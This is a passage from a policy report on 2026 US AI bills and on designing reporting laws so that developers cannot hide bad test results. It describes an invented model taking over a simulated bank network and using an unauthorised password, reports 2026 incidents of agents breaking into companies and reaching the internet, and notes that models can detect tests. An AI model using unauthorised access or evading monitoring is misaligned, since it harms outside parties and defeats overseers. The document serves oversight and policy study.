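| Bill giving CAISI a basis in law | House Science Committee approval on 25 June, before the incidents became public |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduction on 23 July, and a revised outline by late November |
| "Kill switch" for AI systems (Representatives Lieu and Moran) | Introduction |
| Pause on advanced AI (Senator Sanders and Representative Casar) | Announcement in September |
| Senate select committee on AI (Senator Gallego) | Resolution filed in September |
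| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November |

The disclosures had some effect on what legislators proposed. According to Kelley, the Hugging Face break-in led directly to Representative Subramanyam's request that the FRONTIER Act include rules on containing models. The bill itself did not result from the break-in, because its sponsors had published a draft before OpenAI admitted its role.

The loudest reaction in Congress came in September, after Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). OpenAI's long technical report, published about two weeks earlier, had mostly led to letters and requests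 for documents. Earlier news of the hacks may have made members readier to believe Coxon, but an insider's alarming statement seems to have moved more of them than the detailed report did.

Better information did not move the House leadership. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson used them for a bill about data centres. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone. By 28 September, the only step Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

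### Why the bills stalled

Much of the delay was political and had little to do with missing facts. Johnson told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Many Democrats talked about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. A majority leader who opposes a bill can keep it off the floor even when members are well informed.

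Committees also competed for control. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, a summary of a New York Times report, Faisal (2026) blames the stalled push more on rivalry between committees than on disagreement about policy. A select committee might avoid this rivalry, but some House members told Solender's sources that they disliked the idea because it would take work away from existing committees.

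Companies disagreed with one another too. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Such lobbying affects which rules Congress considers and whether it passes any. Better test results would not remove the companies' commercial reasons for preferring one bill to another.

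The dispute over state laws is about who should make the rules. Because the FRONTIER Act would override state reporting laws, a member from California could accept every published finding about Mythos and still vote against the bill to protect SB 53. It is hard to tell how much this dispute slowed the bill in 2026, since party leaders and committee rivalries were holding up other proposals at the same time.

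California, New York and Illinois passed reporting laws with much the same public information that Congress had, though Congress also had classified briefings and a live demonstration of Mythos. Democrats controlled all three state governments, which probably mattered more than any difference in knowledge. Information still affected what the laws contained. California's SB 53, for example, drew on the report by Governor Newsom's experts.

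Ignorance did hold some members back. One committee's senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them. The member admitted that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but thought it would be a waste for committee staff to learn much about it if a select committee could do the work instead. Better evidence about what models can do would help such a member decide whether to believe warnings like Coxon's, provided that staff had time to read it.

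Congress is still asking for some evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing on frontier AI and encryption, *Not If, But When*, for 10 December. Two of the four listed witnesses are from cybersecurity companies, one is from an industry coalition and one is from a research institute. None works for a frontier developer or a government tester, the two groups most likely to have run the models without their safeguards.

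## How to write a reporting law that resists selective disclosure

A company can obey current reporting laws and still keep a bad test result from legislators. The same would be true under the FRONTIER Act. An invented case shows how this would happen, and adding nine clauses to a reporting law would make it harder.

### Twelve test runs and one incident

A very large developer finishes training a model and, in January, starts using it internally as a programmer. In March, its staff test 12 times whether the model can take over a replica of a bank's network. The first nine runs follow the company's safety framework, which calls for safeguards on and 2.5 million tokens per run. The model fails all nine. Two engineers then want to see what a better-funded attacker could do, so for the last three runs they switch the safeguards off and raise the budget to 100 million tokens. The model takes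 over the network in two of them. The engineers file all three runs as exploratory.

In April, during a routine programming job, the model finds a password that nobody gave it and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. An engineer notices an hour later and cuts off its access before it does any damage. The company releases the model, with safeguards, in June.

Two takeovers in 12 runs is 17%, but that average combines two different tests. Under the conditions closest to a well-funded attack, the model succeeded in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, which could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%, but a committee working on bank security would want to know the result.

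### What the FRONTIER Act would show a legislator

When it released the model, the company would publish a report listing each assessment of catastrophic risk "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework". The report would include the nine failures but could omit the two takeovers, because the framework never called for those runs. If the company added that its model could not attack a bank, it might break the bill's ban on conveying a false impression, so its lawyers would tell it to describe only the nine runs.

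The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an "assessment" as a review by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Read literally, the definition excludes a company's own tests, so its report need not list any of them. A court would probably reject that reading, since other parts of the same section assume that developers assess their own models, but the sponsors could remove the doubt with a small edit.

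The company might never disclose the April login, because nobody stole the model's weights and it could argue that it had not lost control of a model it stopped within an hour. If it did report the login, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would learn of it within 72 hours. Congress would see only an anonymous entry in a yearly total, and those totals start in January 2028.

The IVO offers the best chance of exposing the takeovers. It would have a right to the company's records, and its lead partner would have to certify that its report "does not omit any material information". An IVO that asked for all the March logs would find the takeovers and have to report them to the Under Secretary. A legislator would see the published copy, from which the company could redact information to protect its cybersecurity or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A smaller developer would not need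 an IVO.

### 1. Duties that start with computing power or a date

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill of 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. If a duty like that begins only when a company finds such a capability, the company can avoid reporting by not testing. A stronger law would base the duty on facts that don't depend on testing, such as the date or the amount of computing power used in training.

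The FRONTIER Act uses computing power to decide which companies it covers. But its public reports depend on a release or a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a company deploys a model that "necessitates" a new risk assessment. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations prevent it, a company that decides a change needs no new assessment also decides that it owes no new report. If reports were due every six months, they would not depend on the company's decision.

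This clause's main weakness is that thresholds go out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁴ in about four years at the slow estimate, or in just over one year at the fast one. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it run longer on each task, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

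The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which is backwards if Barnett's figures are even roughly right. A stronger law would allow both and also cover any model that matched a covered model's score on the government's own tests.

### 2. Tests registered in advance, with every run reported

Medicine has the best evidence of what happens when the people who run tests also choose which ones to publish. A drug company must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all the trials it registers in support of a new drug, whether or not a journal publishes them. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and several colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published record.

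The FDA's files held 74 antidepressant trials with 12,564 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that made them look positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

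The missing trials made the drugs look better than they were. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the average effect 32% higher in the published trials than in all the data the FDA received. The distortion also varied from drug to drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that using the FDA's data reduced the apparent benefit of fluoxetine (Prozac) by 10% and that of nefazodone by 41%. A doctor could not have corrected for this by discounting every drug equally, and a legislator comparing AI developers has the same problem.

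Some companies hid negative trials more subtly, by publishing them only in articles that merged several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that only nine of the 74 trials had never appeared in any form, but 23 had appeared only in merged articles. About 41% of the trials without positive results were published only this way, while 96% of the positive ones had their own article. Only 5% of the merged articles reached a negative conclusion. A developer could do the same by pooling its test results and reporting only that its model "failed in 83% of network attack tests".

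Registration makes selective disclosure harder, because outsiders know which results to expect. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart and lung trials funded by the US government, whose researchers began registering trials around 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it does leave less room for a good result to arise by chance.

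In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) later repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, which companies had developed when trial registration was becoming normal. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, much better than the 3 of 36 in the earlier comparison, but the other 8 were still missing or misleadingly reported.

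A duty to report also needs enforcement. Since 2007 US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, normally within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Sponsors risked fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet fined anybody.

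Somebody also has to compare the results with the original plan. A team that included Goldacre did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that 354 outcomes the researchers had promised to report were missing, while 357 new ones had appeared without explanation.

An AI developer could register a test by recording the question, the model version, the safeguards, the token budget and the planned number of attempts before the first run. Its testing software would log every run on a covered model, including crashed runs and those that engineers call exploratory, and the company would report all of them. In the invented case, the report would include both the two takeovers and the nine failures. Legislators could make the clause easy to enforce by forbidding a company to release a model until every registered test has a result.

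The main drawback is volume. Anthropic had to search 141,006 test runs for its July review, and no committee could read a description of each. Software would have to produce the report as a table, with a line for each group of identical runs. Recording every attempt could also discourage engineers from trying things out of curiosity, which produced the only alarming result in the invented case.

### 3. A signed statement of what the company did not test

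Registration covers the tests a company ran, but a legislator also needs to know which tests it never ran. In the earlier example of 120 developers, half of the 60 that published nothing were hiding bad scores, and nobody could tell which. If each of the 60 had to sign a statement that it had no results, 30 could do so truthfully, and the other 30 would have to publish their scores or lie.

The statement needs a fixed list to work. A regulator would name the dangers, such as taking over a defended network or helping someone produce a particular class of weapon. The company would mark each one as tested, partly tested or untested, then declare that it had nothing else to report. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing OpenAI's blueprint, similarly thinks public reports need defined fields and a set level of detail.

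A company can honestly sign such a statement and still be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic could have stated that it knew of no break-ins by its models, because it had not yet looked for any. The statement should therefore describe the company's search, including what share of transcripts it reviewed and for which period.

If the law lists the abilities companies must report on, they may test only those, and the list will soon be out of date. A regulator could reduce both problems by updating the list twice a year and ending it with an open question about any other ability that surprised the company's staff.

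### 4. Results with and without safeguards, and the effort behind them

In the invented case, the company's public report would describe only runs with the safeguards on. A clause requiring results both with and without safeguards would force the company to run the tests without them or admit that it hadn't. Legislators may have to state this requirement explicitly. Bowen and colleagues found that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, did not explicitly require both, while the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice did.

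The law would also have to define a model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues suggest that it should at least comply with every request it can fulfil. That would rule out vague terms like Anthropic's "low-refusal".

A description of the elicitation effort would cover the token budget, the number of attempts, the software tools and any extra training. The most useful requirement would be to report results at several token budgets. If a model never took over the network with 2.5 million tokens, but succeeded in one run in five with 25 million and two in three with 100 million, the reader would see that success was still rising when the company stopped testing, and that a criminal who used more tokens might do better.

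The drawback is that the company has to build and keep a version of its model that refuses nothing, which would be an attractive target for thieves. Describing exactly how the testers got the best results would also help attackers. Where security requires it, Bowen and colleagues would let companies publish only whether a model crossed a set threshold, and send the methods and scores to government bodies.

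### 5. Scheduled reports on internal models

A developer that lets only its own staff use its most capable model avoids every duty that begins with a release. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries for the Under Secretary would cover internal use, but the bill does not list what they must contain, so two sentences might be enough in the invented case.

A legislature can adopt Charnock and colleagues' list of what a report should contain and their 90-day schedule for updating the test scores. The list includes the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models. It doesn't include a count of incidents and near misses, which the legislature should add.

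Outside scrutiny of internal systems can uncover problems that no outsider could have known to ask about. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

Companies will object that these reports reveal their strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest using rounded or relative figures, delaying publication briefly and filing the rest confidentially. They accept that a company would still run the risk of a regulator disliking what it reads, but for a legislature that risk is a reason to require the report.

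### 6. A named officer who answers for omissions

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act would all fine the company, not the person who decided to leave something out. The federal bill would require each large developer to file the name of a contact for inquiries, and would fine it $10,000 a day for operating without a current filing, but the contact would not vouch for anything the company reported. The bill would also fine a very large developer for a "material misrepresentation or omission", but only in the report it sends the Under Secretary after each IVO assessment.

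A stronger law would apply the ban on omissions to every filing and require a senior officer to sign each one. The fixed list of tests would also help, because a charge of concealment usually depends on a duty to disclose, which the list would establish.

Financial law gives this clause modest support. After the Enron scandal, Congress made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, and set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that share prices hardly reacted to the first round of certifications, so investors seem to have learned little from them. In 2005, in the first major trial under the law, jurors acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, even though five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

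The signature probably has more effect inside the company, because an officer who faces prison has a reason to ask the engineers for all the logs before signing. Fear of prison could also lead an officer to avoid asking, so the law should punish failing to make reasonable inquiries as well as knowingly omitting information. The main drawback is defensive reporting, where officers send in everything and leave the committee to find what matters.

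### 7. Protected reporting of near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

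The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports, and its staff remove the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for anyone who reported it within ten days, if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all.

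A near-miss clause might have helped in 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that reported such an event within ten days would face no fine for it, unless the event had harmed an outsider or the report left something out. Engineers could also report on their own, as pilots do.

The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents in confidence, but it would require the Under Secretary to review only the reports from developers. The annual report to Congress would cover only incidents the Under Secretary had reviewed, so an engineer's warning could go unread and be left out of it.

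Aviation also shows the limits of collecting data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in existing data covering a little over three years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *ALERT Act* (2026) responded with a section on notifying people of close encounters and analysing the data. A legislature that copies NASA's system should therefore name the officials who must study the reports and respond.

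Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because a description of an AI company's near miss would often reveal which company it was. Protection from fines would matter more than secrecy. The main drawback is that a careless company could use the system to escape punishment. A legislature could limit this by protecting only the first report of each type of failure.

### 8. Surprise re-tests by someone the developer did not choose

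In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads and found one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The same kind of car had passed the official laboratory tests because Volkswagen had written software that recognised them and turned up the pollution controls while they ran. AI companies can also prepare for a test they know about, and some models can detect that they are being tested even if nobody at the company wants them to.

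A set of reforms that included random re-checks made pollution auditors in Gujarat report far more truthfully. The FRONTIER Act's optional re-checks would apply only to very large developers, which could often get them from the IVO they already employed. Under a stronger law, a public lottery would pick the tests to repeat, and government testers or a randomly chosen assessor would run them.

Re-testing the invented model would make its ability to carry out a takeover hard to hide. If its true success rate without safeguards were near two in three, ten runs with 100 million tokens would almost certainly produce a takeover. Even at a rate of 20%, ten runs would have an 89% chance of producing at least one. The re-test would work only if the company handed over the right model. The company could register a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, with each test, and the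 re-tester could check that the codes matched.

Honest testers can get different results, so the law should require a company to explain a mismatch but not treat it as proof of fraud. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to employ people who can run these tests, and the federal testing centre was losing senior officials to the White House in the autumn of 2026.

### 9. Committees as direct recipients

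A law with all the clauses so far could still produce excellent reports that no legislator reads. Under the FRONTIER Act, the detailed filings would go to an official who works for the president's Commerce Secretary. A stronger law would require companies to send the full filings to one committee in each chamber at the same time, and would give each committee's chair and senior minority member equal rights to read them with cleared staff.

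Redactions also need independent review. The Institute for Security and Technology calls the redaction categories in OpenAI's blueprint "broad enough to absorb almost anything" and points out that a yearly compliance audit would not check them. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general challenge a redaction in an IVO's report, but it provides no such review for the company's own reports and does not let Congress start one. One more sentence in the bill would add the two committees' senior members to those who can bring a challenge.

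A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, including members of the minority party, demand information from a federal agency. Democrats used it in 2017 to ask for records about the lease of Donald Trump's hotel in Washington. The agency refused, the members sued, and they dropped the case in 2023 before the Supreme Court could rule. A right like this needs either a deadline and a fast route to court or a way to bypass the agency, such as direct filing.

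The drawback is the risk of leaks, which Congress cannot fully deter. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator who read a company's secrets aloud in the chamber could be punished only by the Senate.

### What the stronger law would show a legislator

| What happened | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Stronger law |
|---|---|---|
| Nine failed attacks, safeguards on | In the public report, in June | In the register from March and in the public report |
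| Two takeovers in three runs, safeguards off | Perhaps a redacted passage in an IVO's report, if the IVO asked for the logs | Reported to both committees with the token budget; the public sees the count |
| Dangers the company did not test | Probably nothing | A signed list, including "no test against a defended network" |
| Login with a stray password | Probably nothing; at most an entry in a yearly total | A near-miss report within ten days, naming the company to the committees |
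| Internal use since January | Nothing; a summary goes to the Under Secretary | A report to both committees every 90 days |

A legislator who read the filing could ask why the company's framework called for only 2.5 million tokens, and whether the supplier knew about the login. Someone who had seen only the June report would not think to ask either question.

The stronger law could still fail. If the engineers had never raised the budget, nobody would have seen a takeover, though the filing would have shown that every run used a small budget with the safeguards on. If they had run the attack on a computer outside the logging system, only a colleague or the company's computing records would have revealed it.

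### Dangers without an agreed measure

Critics can object that a law cannot require companies to report what nobody knows how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that even tests of whether AI can help with hacking and weapons remain unsettled. It warns Congress against overriding the state laws before federal methods exist, because neither system would work in the meantime.

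This objection is strong against a law that sets a safe level of risk, but weaker against the clauses above, which mostly require a company to report what it did and what it saw. A company can report that a model used a password it was not given without first defining "loss of control". According to the same markup, a government could set up transparency rules sooner than any other part of OpenAI's plan, because companies and states have already produced templates.

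Without common methods, though, raw facts are hard to compare. A committee cannot tell whether one company's two takeovers in three runs are worse than another's five in 20 runs on a different network. Companies should be able to answer "no accepted test exists" on the fixed list, and a legislature could use those answers to decide which research to fund.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

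Whether a reporting law catches real events depends on how it defines an incident, and Congress has struggled to settle such definitions. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but by June 2026 the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

Part of the difficulty is that some definitions depend on judgement. To apply "loss of control" or "materially increased catastrophic risk", a company must decide how bad an event was before it decides whether to report it, and the people deciding have an incentive to judge it less serious. Aviation rules avoid much of this problem by listing the events that must be reported. An American airline must immediately notify investigators of an in-flight fire, a mid-air collision or a flight control failure, however well the crew handled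 it.

An AI law could likewise list events that a log can confirm:

- A model entered a computer, account or network that its operators had not authorised.
- A model switched off, altered or got around a monitoring system.
- A model sent an outside organisation something its task did not call for.
- Staff stopped a test or a job because of what the model was doing.

The 2026 cases and the login in the invented case would all have qualified, whether or not anyone lost control. In the 2026 cases, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in May, Claude models broke into three companies, and another Claude model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

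A list like this will also include trivial events, such as a coding agent that opens the wrong shared folder. A legislature can accept that if most reports take little work. Developers would have to report harm to outsiders and theft of weights within 72 hours, and could list everything else in a monthly file with a line for each event. NASA's staff sort through 100,000 aviation reports a year, so the volume is manageable if somebody pays for staff to read the reports.

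Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with them, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes. It can then report only what others tell it, and no list of required disclosures can fix that. The law therefore needs to give victims a way to report harm to officials, who must be required to read the reports.

### Leaks of dangerous detail

These clauses would send companies' most sensitive findings to more people, which makes leaks more likely. The law can reduce that risk by treating results and methods separately. A criminal who learned that a model took over a simulated bank in two of three attempts would learn little except that such attacks are possible. The transcripts are more dangerous because they show how to carry one out. Companies could file the results with the committees and keep the transcripts on their own premises, where cleared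 staff could read them.

Two kinds of filing are riskier to publish. A list of untested dangers shows attackers where a company's safeguards may be weak, so the full list should stay confidential. A report may also mention a flaw that someone else has not yet fixed. Security researchers usually give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A law could allow the same delay for the public version of a report while requiring the company to send the committees their version immediately.

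### Small firms

The Institute for Security and Technology describes the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan as a "tollbooth" that start-ups would reach just as they tried to join the leading companies. Evidence from medicine suggests that size affects compliance. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors who ran many trials were far more likely to report results on time than those who ran few. Companies also did better than universities, probably because they had staff whose job was to report results.

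The burden is tolerable at the present threshold. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations usually costs at least tens of millions of dollars in computing. Hiring five people at $300,000 each to keep the register and write the reports would cost $1.5 million a year, or 3% of a $50 million training run. The law could require the yearly audits, re-tests and 90-day reports only from the companies that spend the most, and require just an automatic log, the signed list and incident reports from the others.

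The conflict will get worse if legislators lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. On Barnett's faster estimate, in little more than a year a company could match today's leading models with a hundredth of their training budgets. The legislature would then have to choose between requiring a ten-person company to keep a register and leaving its model unreported.
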